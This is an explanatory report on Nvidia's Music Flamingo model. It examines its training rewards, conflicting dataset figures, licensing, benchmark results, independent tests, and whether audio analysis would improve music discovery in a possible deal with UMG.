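- **Format:** An answer earns 1 point if the reasoning and the final answer each appear between the correct markers, and 0 otherwise. When all five answers follow the format, the extra point raises the mean as well and changes nothing.
- **Accuracy:** For questions, the software compares the final answer with the stored one and gives credit only for a match.
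- **Metadata:** For captions, the software counts words that match a structured list of facts about the song and divides the count by the number of categories in the list.

Exact matching can misgrade answers. In the published question about "Gidenler Dönmez", option B is the chord D, and option D is the chord F. A reply of "B" would be right but might get no credit, while a reply of "D" that referred to the fourth option would be wrong but might get full credit. Ghosh and colleagues mention that the software standardizes answers before comparing them, which may prevent these errors, but they do not explain how.

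A more serious weakness of the metadata reward is that it doesn't penalize false details. A caption earns credit for each word that matches the song's metadata. One published list, for an Americana song, has 11 categories, with entries such as 125 beats per minute, G minor, banjo, mandolin, and themes of forgiveness and betrayal. A caption for that song loses nothing for mentioning a drum kit that isn't there, and giving the tempo as 126 earns no more than giving it as 60. Longer captions have more chances to match, so the reward encourages the model to include as much as possible. In the team's own comparison of five songs, Music Flamingo's main fault was adding chords and percussion that the recordings did not seem to contain. The captions in the training data encouraged the same habit, so the reward may not be the only cause.

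The reward rules in the paper check whether certain words appear, and those words come from captions like the one for "925". The rules do not check music theory, although the team describes the rewards on the project page as favoring "theory-correct explanations".

### Conflicting numbers

The size of the training set depends on which account one reads:

| What was counted | Figure | Where it appears |
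|---|---|---|
| Songs | About 3 million | Technical paper |
| Songs | More than 4 million | University of Maryland |
| Songs | About 2 million | Nvidia's project page |
| MF-Skills examples | More than 4 million | Paper's introduction |
| MF-Skills examples | 5.2 million (3.4 million captions, 1.8 million questions) | Paper's account of the labelling |
| MF-Skills examples | 3 million | Paper's list of training data |
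| MF-Skills examples | 3 million (2.1 million captions, 0.9 million questions) | Nvidia's project page |
| MF-Think examples | 300,000 | Paper's introduction |
| MF-Think examples | 176,000 | Paper's account of the reasoning stage and its list of training data |

Most of these figures would make sense if the dataset existed in two versions, a larger one with about 3 million songs and 5.2 million examples and a smaller one with about 2 million songs and 3 million examples. The list of training data matches the smaller version, so the model may have learned from fewer songs than the 3 million usually cited. The University of Maryland's "over 4 million songs" seems to be a mistaken reference to the "4M+" examples in the paper's introduction. For MF-Think, 176,000 is the better figure because it appears with a breakdown and in the list of what the team used.

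Ghosh and colleagues say only that the audio totals between 10,000 and 1 million hours. At four minutes per song, 2 million songs would last about 130,000 hours and 3 million about 200,000, so either count fits the range. The uncertainty matters for copyright as well as for science, because each song is a recording that somebody copied. Ghosh and colleagues do not say where they got the recordings.

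### What Nvidia released, and on what terms

Anyone can download Music Flamingo's weights, the parameters needed to run it, under the NVIDIA OneWay Noncommercial License, but the model's page limits its use to "non-commercial research purposes only". Ghosh and colleagues call the model "open-source" in the paper and "fully open" on that page, but "open weights" is more accurate because open-source licences normally allow commercial use. A streaming service could test the model but would need a separate agreement with Nvidia to build a product on it.

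UMG may have such an agreement. The non-commercial licence would not stop Nvidia from giving a partner broader rights to its own work. But according to the page, parts of the dataset's production also fall under the Qwen Research License and OpenAI's terms of use, and Nvidia cannot waive other companies' conditions. For a commercial version, Nvidia might need their permission or have to regenerate some of the captions with different tools.

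The team promised to release its code and datasets under a "research-only license", and Nvidia's project page links to MF-Skills. In the paper's ethics statement, the team also promised not to release copyrighted audio or lyrics. It can easily withhold the audio by publishing a dataset of captions and links, but withholding lyrics is harder because its sample captions quote lines from choruses.

### What "extending" the model could mean

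Kerris's word "extending" could mean fine-tuning the model or running it unchanged over UMG's catalog, and the plan to "build upon" the model that Bloomberg reported is no more specific. A third possibility is to connect the model to better metadata, and the companies could combine all three:

| Possible method | What it would copy | What would remain | How an artist could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
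| Fine-tuning | Full recordings, and any lyrics used as training text | Changed weights | UMG or Nvidia would have to retrain the model |
| Search index | Each recording, at least briefly, for analysis | Descriptions or numerical codes for every song | UMG could delete the entry |
| Better metadata | Credits, dates and possibly official lyrics, but no recordings | A more accurate database | UMG could delete or restrict the entry |

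Fine-tuning would be technically easy to start. The model's page includes sample code that pairs a song with a question, such as what key the song is in, and the correct answer. UMG's catalog is attractive more for the quality of the answers it could provide than for its number of songs. A record company has official lyrics and credits, and sometimes notes from the recording sessions. These could replace estimates from analysis programs and avoid errors like those in "925". The risk is that the model memorizes some of the lyrics.

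A listener could search an index of the model's descriptions by asking for "something like this but sadder". The software would find the closest entries and pass them to a language model, which would write the reply. If the descriptions quoted lyrics, the index could contain protected text, so UMG would need to decide whether to leave the lyrics out.

Better metadata might come from sources other than the audio. *AllMusicCaps*, a research dataset, contains only track identifiers and captions that a language model derived from professional album reviews. UMG could build something similar from its own records and connect it to Music Flamingo. This would help most where the automatic labelling failed. For example, the MF-Skills caption for "Californie", a song by the French rapper Bené, includes a description of the lyrics' themes as well as a note that the full lyrics are unavailable.

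The word "extending" fits fine-tuning best, but the discovery feature that Kerris described would need an index even if Nvidia fine-tuned the model. Music Flamingo can take in only about 20 minutes of audio at a time, so a catalog of millions of tracks would not fit in its input, and fine-tuning does not enable a model to reliably list the songs it trained on. UMG could therefore offer conversational search without letting Nvidia train on its recordings. Fine-tuning might make the descriptions more accurate, but the companies would have to show that the improvement justifies the additional copying.

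## How well Music Flamingo understands music in tests

The case for fine-tuning Music Flamingo on UMG's catalog depends partly on how accurate the model already is. In November 2025, Ghosh and colleagues reported that it beat earlier audio-language models on 12 of 13 tests. Other researchers have since run their own tests, and the model did much worse on most of them.

### The scores in the paper

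Most of the paper's tests are question-and-answer exams. Others require the model to name an instrument or a genre, or to write out the lyrics. The table gives the main results, next to the best earlier model in the team's comparison:

| Test | Task | Music Flamingo | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuChoMusic (revised version) | Multiple-choice questions on style, instruments, mood and theory | 74.58% | 52.10% (Qwen3-Omni) |
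| MMAU-Pro, music part | Questions written and checked by experts | 65.6% | 64.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| MMAR, music part | Questions that need several steps of reasoning | 48.66% | 46.12% (Qwen2.5-Omni) |
| Music AVQA | Questions about filmed performances | 73.6% | 76.7% (Audio Flamingo 3) |
| Medley-Solos-DB | Name the solo instrument | 90.86% | 85.80% (Audio Flamingo 2) |
| GTZAN | Name the genre | 84.45% | 80.00% (Pengi) |
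| Opencpop | Transcribe Chinese lyrics | 12.9% word error rate | 53.7% (GPT-4o) |
| MUSDB18 | Transcribe English lyrics | 19.6% word error rate | 32.7% (GPT-4o) |

Music Flamingo's lead on MuChoMusic is large, at about 270 of the test's 1,187 questions. MMAU-Pro has 1,618 music questions, according to Weck, Puentes and colleagues (2026) in *HumMusQA*, so the 0.7-point lead there is only about 11 questions and could easily be luck. Without reinforcement learning, Music Flamingo scored 63.9% on MMAU-Pro's music questions, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 69.5% on MuChoMusic, still far ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. Its one loss was on Music AVQA, to Audio Flamingo 3, the model the team had started from.

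The lyrics scores are word error rates, so lower is better:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

If a singer's line is "I left my coat beside the river when you called" and a model transcribes it as "I left my boat beside river when you called me", one of the ten words is wrong ("boat"), one is missing ("the") and an extra one has been added ("me"), so the error rate is 3/10, or 30%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an error rate slightly above 30% in English. Music Flamingo made about one error for every five English words and one for every eight Chinese ones. That is probably good enough to work out what a song is about, but a publisher could not print the transcripts.

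Surprisingly, the model did better in Chinese. This may be due more to the recordings than to the languages. Opencpop, the Chinese collection, was made for training synthetic singing voices, so its vocals are probably cleaner than those on a finished record.

### What the expert listeners found

The team also ran two studies in which trained musicians compared Music Flamingo's descriptions with those of Qwen3-Omni, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a percentage doesn't show what a long description gets wrong. The first study used eight songs, four in English and four in Brazilian Portuguese, half of them by stars such as ABBA and half by lesser-known artists. The second used five songs in five languages. "Ai Se Eu Te Pego" was in both, so the musicians covered 12 songs in all.

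Music Flamingo was most reliable on tempo and key, which the other models often left out. It estimated the tempo of "Ai Se Eu Te Pego" at 93.75 beats per minute, close to the hit version's 96, while rival models gave figures between 128 and 140. For "Jim & Pam", by the American singer Annika Wells, it gave about 158, twice the pulse that a listener would tap along to, which the team accepted as a valid double-time reading. When it got the key wrong, it usually confused a major key with its relative minor. In one case, its answer was more accurate than the published metadata, which lists "Enamorados", by the singer Niuver, as C major. The model identified the key as A minor, where the harmony centers.

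Music Flamingo was weaker on genre, especially Brazilian genres, and Gemini was slightly better at it. Music Flamingo labelled "Ai Se Eu Te Pego" as forró, a dance style built around the accordion, apparently because the song has an accordion. The song is actually sertanejo, roughly Brazilian country music. Music Flamingo also linked "Trava u doma", the Soviet rock song, to a revival of the 2000s. UMG has music from all over the world, and a wrong genre would hinder someone searching for sertanejo more than a tempo that is off by two beats per minute.

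The most serious fault was invented detail. "Jim & Pam" has a sparse acoustic backing with claps and finger snaps, but Music Flamingo's description included a drum machine and a synthesizer bass. For "La fille" it added a drum kit played with brushes and chords that the song does not seem to contain. The experts noticed that a model that had chosen the wrong genre tended to add instruments typical of that genre. GPT-4o invented less, mainly because it rarely named specific chords.

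GPT-4o and Gemini also described famous songs in more detail than obscure ones. This suggests that they recognized the recordings and drew on text about them, which would not help with a new artist nobody has written about.

These studies are useful as a catalog of typical errors, but 12 songs are far too few to estimate how often the errors occur. The team chose the songs and did not report how many experts there were or any scores from them.

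### Where the comparison favors Music Flamingo

One of the 12 wins came on SongCaps, the team's own test, in which human raters and GPT-5 give descriptions of 1,000 songs a score out of ten. The human raters gave Music Flamingo 8.3, against 6.5 for the older Audio Flamingo 3. For coverage, GPT-5 gave Music Flamingo 8.8 and the older model 6.7. Longer descriptions tend to score higher for coverage, and Audio Flamingo 3's are short. Music Flamingo's score for correctness is 8.9 in the paper's table of results but 8.0 in its text. If GPT-5 compared the descriptions with references from the same automated process that labelled the training songs, it would also have rewarded Music Flamingo for repeating that process's mistakes. GPT-5 was the only grader for two of the other wins, on the Music Instruct and MusicCaps tests.

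The team lists NSynth, MusicCaps, Music AVQA and MUSDB18 as training material, but it also used all four to test the model. Researchers usually divide a collection into separate parts for training and testing, so this overlap doesn't mean that the model was trained on the exact test questions. But it was trained on similar material, and a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o may not have been.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison includes only audio-language models. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and encourage others to add specialist tools for music analysis. Even the simple genre classifier they trained on the encoder's codes scored 91% on GTZAN, compared with 84% for the complete Music Flamingo. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on GTZAN's labels and only for that task. Still, a company that only needs genre labels may not need an 8-billion-parameter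 model.

The gap is much wider for pitch. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared five audio-language models with two specialist pitch detectors on 28 tasks. It did not include Music Flamingo, but it did include Audio Flamingo Next, a later Nvidia model trained on much of the same music data. Audio Flamingo Next averaged 18.7%, against 73.2% and 75.2% for the specialists. It named 36% of single notes correctly, while the specialists named at least 95%, and it identified the type of chord in 9.9% of cases, against 58.9% and 77.6%. The best audio-language model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus, averaged 53.9%. An earlier comparison, *CMI-Bench* (2025), also found a significant gap between audio-language models and systems trained for particular music tasks.

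Specialist tools make mistakes too. *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of invented content in music descriptions, checked its measuring tools against experts. Essentia, the program that supplied the keys for Music Flamingo's training, agreed with the experts on the key of 79% of 67 clips, even though the team had kept only clips where the program was confident. Another program agreed with them on whether the tempo was slow, medium or fast in 73% of clips. So a fair number of the keys that Music Flamingo learned from may have been wrong.

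Liu and colleagues did not test Music Flamingo either, but Audio Flamingo 3 performed best overall of the nine models they tested. All nine made errors about vocals, which is a concern for UMG because most pop songs have a singer.

### How a model can answer without the music

In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested how well 11 text-only language models could answer the original MuChoMusic questions from the wording alone. Random guessing would score 25%, but eight of the models scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%.

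One question was which instrument starts a piece, with the options synthesizer, "rueful tune", acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only model from Meta, ruled out "rueful tune" because it is not an instrument. It then reasoned that songs often open with an acoustic guitar, especially in folk, rock and pop, and answered correctly. The original test contains many options like "rueful tune", which are true of the piece but don't answer the question. These options are easy to eliminate, and they also hint at what the music is like.

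Zang and colleagues kept the questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong answers. They first defined a "perceptual index", which measures how strongly the wrong answers attract a model that has no access to the music:

perceptual index = probability given to the wrong answers / probability given to all the answers

If a text-only model gives the correct answer, acoustic guitar, a probability of 0.45, and gives synthesizer 0.25, vocals 0.25 and "rueful tune" 0.05, the index is 0.55. A model that gave each option an equal probability of 0.25 would have an index of 0.75. The original MuChoMusic questions averaged 0.427, so the text-only model gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.57 on average.

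The team then had a language model write a large pool of plausible wrong answers in the same style as the right one. A second model scored them, and the team kept the four most tempting for each question. Each trial shows the correct answer with three of those four. The average index rose to 0.861, and text-only models fell to about chance. Audio-language models also fell to chance or below when the team replaced the music with random noise, as expected if the test depends on the sound.

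Ghosh and colleagues used this revised version, so Music Flamingo's 74.58% is harder to dismiss than a similar score on the original would be. It is the best evidence in the paper that the model gets real information from the recordings. But the revision did not fix the questions themselves. Zang and colleagues found two whose correct answer is "Not specified in the description", and 17 that mention a recording's location, which nobody can tell from the sound. When they had an AI model review all 1,187 questions, it flagged 201 as faulty, although some of its objections were mistaken.

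### Independent tests of Music Flamingo

Three groups with no apparent connection to Nvidia have published direct tests of Music Flamingo in 2026. Weck and colleagues used 320 questions from music theory experts. Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues (2026), in *PianoBench*, took 250 questions from the spoken commentary in piano lessons on YouTube. Rajesh, Sethuraman and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis*, tested whether models can identify keys and key changes. All three also tested Audio Flamingo 3, so their results indicate how much the extra training on music achieved:

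| Test | Chance | Audio Flamingo 3 | Music Flamingo | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written questions | 25% | 58.1% | 58.5% | 64.3% (Qwen2.5-Omni) |
| Piano lessons, original recordings | 25% | 37.2% | 42.4% | 80.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Key of 60 guitar recordings | About 4% | 50% | 62% | 62% (Music Flamingo) |
| Major or minor after a key change, in pairs | 25% | 0% | 0% | 17% (Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

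The first result is the most damaging because the expert-written questions range from mood and instruments to harmony. After training on millions of music examples, Music Flamingo scored only 0.4 points higher than its predecessor and lower than a general-purpose model of similar size. Its answers were also less consistent. Weck and colleagues asked each question four times, with the options in a different order each time. Music Flamingo chose the same answer every time for only 39.1% of the questions, compared with 55.0% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 66.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

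When the team replaced the music with noise or silence, Music Flamingo still scored about 42%, so the real recording added only about 16 points. Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about as much, which suggests the small gain is partly a fault of the test. Experts tried to write equally plausible options but still left clues. For example, a question about a "very popular type of synthesizer sound" points to "supersaw", since the other options are basic waveforms such as sine and square.

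The piano questions are about much smaller details, such as the notes, chords or accompaniment in a clip that typically lasts 11 seconds. The music training may have helped here, since Music Flamingo beat its predecessor by about five points on the original recordings and seven on synthesized versions. But its score of 42.4% is near the bottom of the range that other models scored without hearing the music, 41.2% to 63.6%. Bradshaw and colleagues could not test Music Flamingo without audio because it did not follow instructions consistently in that condition. They suspect that captions of whole songs are poorly suited to teaching such details, and that models need descriptions tied to specific moments.

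Music Flamingo did best on the guitar recordings. It named the key correctly in 62% of them, against 8% and 15% for two Gemini models, which supports the expert listeners' view that key is one of its strengths. Its 0% on key changes comes partly from strict scoring. Each item is a pair of short synthetic piano pieces, one moving to a major key and one to a minor key, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that always chooses "major" scores zero. Music Flamingo could apparently name the key of a real recording but could not tell these pairs apart.

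Rajesh and colleagues also gave the models a wrong key label for each guitar recording. Music Flamingo adopted the wrong label every time, even for recordings whose key it had identified correctly from the sound. Audio Flamingo 3 did so a third of the time. If UMG connects its metadata to Music Flamingo, the model would probably repeat errors in the metadata even when the recording contradicts them. It may also use correct metadata poorly. When the three open models in the study were asked whether the new key was major or minor, and a report gave that key as "D major", they answered 57% to 81% of pairs correctly, although all three correctly identified D major as major when asked directly.

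Music Flamingo looks much better in *Jamendo-MT-QA* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test with questions that compare two songs. It answered 77.4% of the yes/no questions and 89.7% of the short-answer questions correctly, beating every rival on both. But the researchers used Music Flamingo's own descriptions of the songs to write the questions and answers. The test therefore measures, to a large extent, whether the model's answers match its own descriptions, and even with this advantage it got almost a quarter of the yes/no questions wrong.

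### Audio Flamingo Next and newer rivals

Nvidia and the University of Maryland had a successor ready by April 2026. *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general model for speech, music and other sounds. It was trained on about a million hours of audio, including the Music Flamingo data, and accepts recordings of up to 30 minutes. One version writes time-stamped notes on what happens in a recording and combines them into an answer, so a user can go to the relevant moment and check.

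For music, the new model is about level with Music Flamingo:

| Test | Music Flamingo | Audio Flamingo Next |
|---|---|---|
| MuChoMusic | 74.58% | 75.6% |
| MMAU, music part | 76.83% | 75.3% (best version) |
| Medley-Solos-DB | 90.86% | 92.13% |
| NSynth, instrument | 80.7% | 81.7% |
| NSynth, source of the sound | 75.89% | 66.7% |
| SongCaps, coverage and correctness | 8.8 and 8.9 | 8.8 and 8.9 |

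Ghosh and colleagues present a score of 66.7% on NSynth as a gain over the previous best of 62.0%, but the Music Flamingo paper had already reported 75.89%.

The longer inputs would help mainly with symphonies and DJ sets. The benefit of the time stamps for music is less clear. The 43,000 reasoning examples that teach the method came from sources such as film trailers, mystery stories and long conversations. In PitchBench, Audio Flamingo Next scored 0% on all three note-timing tasks, which allowed errors of up to a quarter of a second. PitchBench tested the question-answering version, so the version with time-stamped reasoning might do better. The developers warn that reasoning over long recordings remains difficult when the evidence is sparse or far apart.

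Commercial models are now well ahead on some tasks. On the original piano recordings, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.0% and Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus 63.2%. Two of Nvidia's newer general models, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and Nemotron Audex, scored 48.4% and 39.6%. But the ranking depends heavily on the test. In PitchBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 14.9% of single notes, fewer than half as many as Audio Flamingo Next.

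Cost may matter as much as accuracy to a company with millions of tracks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 59.0%, in *Music I Care About* (2026), a test that covers recordings, sheet music and written notation. But answering 300 questions took 12 hours and cost $58. At that price, asking one question about each of a million tracks would cost almost $200,000. Prices are falling quickly, and UMG would surely negotiate. Still, a small model that UMG can run on its own hardware has an advantage that accuracy scores don't show.

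Models in that test did worst on recordings and best on written notation, and the piano results show how large this difference can be. Bradshaw and colleagues converted each clip into a list of notes, with their pitch, timing and loudness, and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as text. The model answered 93.2% of the questions correctly, up from 56.8% without the notes. Today's strongest models can evidently reason about music quite well once something else has extracted the notes. UMG could therefore combine a specialist transcription program with a general language model, and might not need Music Flamingo for detailed analysis. However, a finished pop record, in which drums, vocals and effects overlap, is much harder to transcribe than a solo piano, which software can transcribe fairly accurately.

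## Whether analysing the sound of songs helps listeners find music

The deal's first promise is better discovery for listeners and new artists, which would take more than accurate descriptions of songs. Experiments with other audio models suggest that this is partly realistic. Analysing the sound helps listeners find songs that few people have played, but adds little once a service has plenty of listening data.

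### Two ways to recommend a song

Collaborative filtering recommends songs on the basis of other people's behavior. Content-based recommendation uses the song itself, including its sound, lyrics and genre.

Suppose a music service has four listeners. Ana, Ben and Cleo have played song A, Ana and Ben have also played song B, and Dan has played only song C. Song N came out this morning and has no plays. The service is choosing a song to suggest to Cleo, one she hasn't played.

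A simple form of collaborative filtering compares the audiences of two songs:

similarity = shared listeners / √(listeners of one song × listeners of the other)

Songs A and B share two listeners, so their similarity is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. Songs A and C share none, so theirs is 0. Song N has no listeners, so the formula gives 0/0 and the service has no data for comparing it with other songs. The service recommends B to Cleo but doesn't recommend N to anyone, so N gets no plays and still can't be recommended the next day.

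Now suppose that software rates how electronic and how acoustic each recording sounds, from 0 to 1:

| Song | Electronic | Acoustic | Similarity to A, by audience | Similarity to A, by sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | – | – |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.32 |
| N | 0.8 | 0.3 | Undefined | 0.99 |

The last column is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two songs have their ratings in similar proportions. For A and N it is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.92 × 0.85), or about 0.99, where 0.92 and 0.85 are the lengths of the arrows you get by plotting each song's ratings. Cleo now gets N first. Any other recording with the same ratings would rank equally high, including a dull one or an AI-generated imitation. Real systems use hundreds of numbers per song, which makes such ties rarer, but those numbers still don't measure whether a song is any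 good.

### What streaming services already do

The University of Maryland contrasts Music Flamingo with streaming services that "rely on clicks and user behavior rather than musical analysis". User behaviour does matter most to the services, but they also take the music into account. On a help page updated in March 2026, Spotify says its most important input is a listener's "taste profile", which is built from actions such as searching, skipping and saving. It also lists characteristics of the content, such as genre and release date. According to Hypebot, a music trade site, Spotify adds a basic audio analysis of qualities such as danceability and loudness to its collaborative filtering.

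*Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (Delcluze, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes how Deezer, a French streaming service, tags its catalog by genre, mood, country and decade. Deezer bases these tags on audio analysis, artist biographies and the judgment of professional editors.

Services also let listeners ask for music in words. In July 2024, Deezer began testing a tool that turns written requests into playlists, and by that October it had extended the tool to 20% of premium users, according to *Text2Playlist* (2025). Spotify has since introduced playlists that a language model builds from a typed message. One of Spotify's own examples, quoted in Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify*, is "music from my top artists from the last five years". A service can answer that request using the user's listening history, without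 analysing any audio.

UMG and Nvidia would therefore be competing with systems that already combine data on listeners' behavior, some audio analysis and language models. Music Flamingo could add much more detail about each song, but it is unclear whether that detail would improve the choice of songs.

### What audio adds when a song has plenty of plays

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Pretrained Audio Representations Help Music Recommendation?*, tested six audio encoders on two collections of listening histories, each with about 5,000 popular tracks and 8,000 to 9,000 listeners. They hid the last song in each listener's history and checked whether it appeared among 50 suggestions. As a control, they replaced the audio codes with random numbers, which contain no information about the music. The table gives the share of hidden songs found in each collection:

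| How the system chose songs | Random numbers | Best audio encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Closest in sound to the listener's past songs | 0.8% and 0.9% | 3.7% and 4.4% |
| Patterns in the order people play songs | 46.2% and 45.9% | 47.0% and 46.8% |
| Generating a code for the next song | 27.8% and 27.5% | 32.8% and 32.2% |

Sound alone was about five times better than chance but still missed more than 95% of the songs. The system that learned from the order of plays found almost half of them, and adding audio improved it by less than one percentage point. Audio helped the code-generating system more, by about five points. This may matter to Spotify. *From Listening History to Steerable Recommendations*, by Spotify engineer Verma (2025), explains that the company converts its catalog into codes for a language model. But in the experiment, the code-generating system still did much worse than the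 one that learned from the order of plays, even when the latter started from random numbers.

An encoder's accuracy at analyzing music did not predict how well it found songs by sound either. MERT had identified keys better than Music Flamingo's encoder, but it found songs no better than two encoders designed for speech, though it was at a disadvantage because it was given only five seconds of each track. The best encoder, CLAP-Music, was trained on recordings paired with text, which is mildly encouraging for Music Flamingo because its encoder was also trained with captions.

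A related comparison, *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems* (2026), suggests that skill at music analysis helps in recommending new songs. Jukebox, an older OpenAI model that does well on music analysis tasks, gave the best results for new songs, but for songs with a listening history it did worse than a decades-old method of summarizing a sound's tone.

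### New songs and new artists

The best live evidence comes from NetEase Cloud Music, a large Chinese streaming service. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Semantic Residual Quantization for Multimodal-Joint Interest Modeling in Music Recommendation*, added audio and text features to its recommendation model in February 2025, when the model was serving tens of millions of users a day. They compared the result with the existing model in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a service to different groups of users:

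| Change against the existing model | All tracks | Tracks under 30 days old |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a song | +2.81% | +5.98% |
| Playing a song to the end | +0.95% | +2.2% |
| Listening hours | Not reported | +3.05% |

The gains for new tracks were about twice as large, as one would expect if content makes up for missing plays, but they were still modest. Listeners saved about 106 new songs for every 100 they had saved before. The team did not test audio separately from text, which included titles, genre tags and lyrics, so the sound may account for only part of the gain. New tracks are also not necessarily by new artists, since a superstar's latest single counts as new.

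A new song's artist is often a better guide to who will play it than its sound. In *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation*, Tamm, Meehan and colleagues (2026) trained several systems on past listening and used them to predict who would play songs released afterwards. Adding information about the audience for the artist's earlier songs often made the predictions two or three times as accurate as using audio alone.

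Sound still helped when combined with that information. In the larger test, with 22,372 new tracks, the simplest method treated a new song as the average of the artist's earlier ones. Its top 20 suggestions included 6.1% of the new songs that people went on to play. Giving more weight to the earlier songs that sounded most like the new one raised this to 9.8%, and the team's more elaborate model reached 18.4%. In the smaller test, with 1,474 tracks, the same weighting by sound made almost no difference.

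UMG already knows which artist made each of its records, so it could get much of this benefit without Music Flamingo. The method fails for artists with no earlier songs, who accounted for 15% of the plays of new tracks in one dataset and 6.5% in the other. Tamm and colleagues suggest that a service should fall back on the track itself for these artists. Audio analysis therefore matters most for debut artists, but the experiment left them out.

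Artists who are past their debut but still obscure have a different problem, popularity bias. Recommendation systems favor songs that are already popular, which gives those songs more plays and makes the systems favor them even more. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) found this tendency in both algorithms it tested on data from Last.fm, a site that tracks what people listen to. Popularity bias can also lead customers to leave a service. In *Stay or Stray* (2026), which used about 410 million interactions from a commercial music platform, the listeners who left had tended to click on songs further down the list, apparently because they preferred niche music.

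Adding audio does not eliminate popularity bias. In a larger catalog, with all six encoders, Li and colleagues' code-generating system found 22% to 26% of the hidden songs that were among the more popular four-fifths of tracks, but less than 1% of those in the least popular fifth. A service can also reduce the bias by changing what it rewards, without knowing more about the music. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The art and science of recommender systems* describes research with Spotify's Mounia Lalmas which found that a system can steer people towards less popular content without reducing their engagement.

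Services also have commercial reasons to promote some songs over others. Under Spotify's Discovery Mode, a label or artist can make a song more likely to appear in personalized sessions, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams. Even if a new artist's song were described better, a service might still recommend a promoted song instead.

### Why a good caption can lead to a bad recommendation

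A caption describes a song, but a recommendation also depends on the listener. Two bright synth-pop songs at 125 beats per minute may have nearly identical captions, yet a Taylor Swift fan may love one and skip the other. She may then play a folk ballad because it reminds her of the same summer as the song she loved. Captions miss that link. Listening data captures it, but not the reason for it.

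Some of what listeners look for is not in the recording. According to the January release, as quoted by SoundGuys, listeners would be able to search by "emotional narrative and cultural resonance". Deezer's system titled one playlist "Clair Obscur", after the video game its tracks came from, and another "Star Ac", after a French television show on which the artists had appeared. It could do this because it had the artists' names and the titles users had given their own playlists. A model with only the audio would probably have titled these playlists by genre.

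Errors in a caption can also lead a service to recommend a song to the wrong listeners. Music Flamingo's wrong genre label hardly matters for a worldwide hit such as "Ai Se Eu Te Pego", because the service could use data from millions of plays to correct it. A new Brazilian singer has no such data. If a wrong label sends the song to its first hundred listeners and they skip it, the service may treat the song as bad. New artists therefore stand to gain the most from audio analysis but are also the most vulnerable to its errors, especially in genres where the model is weak.

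Captions can also help by persuading people to try music a service has already chosen for them. In September and October 2025, Deezer gave some users short descriptive titles for their daily playlists, while others kept the generic ones. Deezer chose the songs in the same way for both groups. Delcluze and colleagues found that with descriptive titles, the share of users who played a recommended playlist rose by 24.9%, and the share who saved tracks or listened at length with few skips rose by 11.5%.

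These effects are much larger than NetEase's, but the measures are different, and Deezer's captions were compared with titles that told users almost nothing. The captions were at most 16 characters long, and a full set, covering about 5,000 groups of artists, cost about a dollar to write with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Captions this short do not require a 450-word analysis. Music Flamingo might still be useful for obscure music, because Deezer had less information about less popular songs and its captions for them were worse. Deezer also held back the captions in German and Spanish, two of its five languages, because they were not good enough.

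### Searches that listening data cannot answer

The best argument for describing songs in detail is that people can then search for things like a sad song with a cheerful tune or a waltz with a drum machine. A service can't find these using only records of who played what.

*Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a NetEase AI agent that builds playlists from typed requests and has reached more than a million users. One user asked for "niche Icelandic post-punk". The agent searched by region and genre but found only three songs, too few for a playlist, so it widened the search to Nordic post-punk and alternative rock and added a search for a "cold Icelandic atmosphere". This produced 42 candidates, from which it made a playlist of 15. The playlist was close to the request, but most of its songs may have been neither Icelandic nor post-punk.

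In a one-month A/B test, access to the product raised NetEase's main measure of playlist retention by more than two percentage points and a measure of engagement by more than a minute. The company did not define either measure precisely. The test compared users with and without the product, so it shows that people like making playlists from words, but not whether audio analysis made the playlists better.

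Many of the agent's failures were unrelated to sound. It could mistake "Africa", the Toto song, for the continent. On a set of difficult requests, it misidentified artists or songs 17.4% of the time, and checking its interpretation against the catalog reduced this to 9.6%. Early versions fell back on popular songs when requests were too specific, which works against lesser-known artists.

AI systems can struggle to combine words and sound when recommending music. *MusiCRS* (Surana, Namburi and colleagues, 2025) collected 477 Reddit conversations in which people asked for music, and gave AI systems the text, the audio or both. The systems often did best with only one of the two. Conversation may still help people in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. In *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (Yun and Lim, 2025), 12 people kept diaries for three weeks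 while using customized versions of ChatGPT to find music. Talking to the chatbot helped them work out what they wanted and understand their own taste. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and the study did not depend on a model like Music Flamingo.

### A test that would settle the matter

UMG and Nvidia would need a streaming service as a partner, because the services hold most of the listening data. The service could randomly assign its users to one of three versions:

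- its current system
- the same system with UMG's credits, genre labels and artist histories
- that improved system with Music Flamingo's descriptions as well

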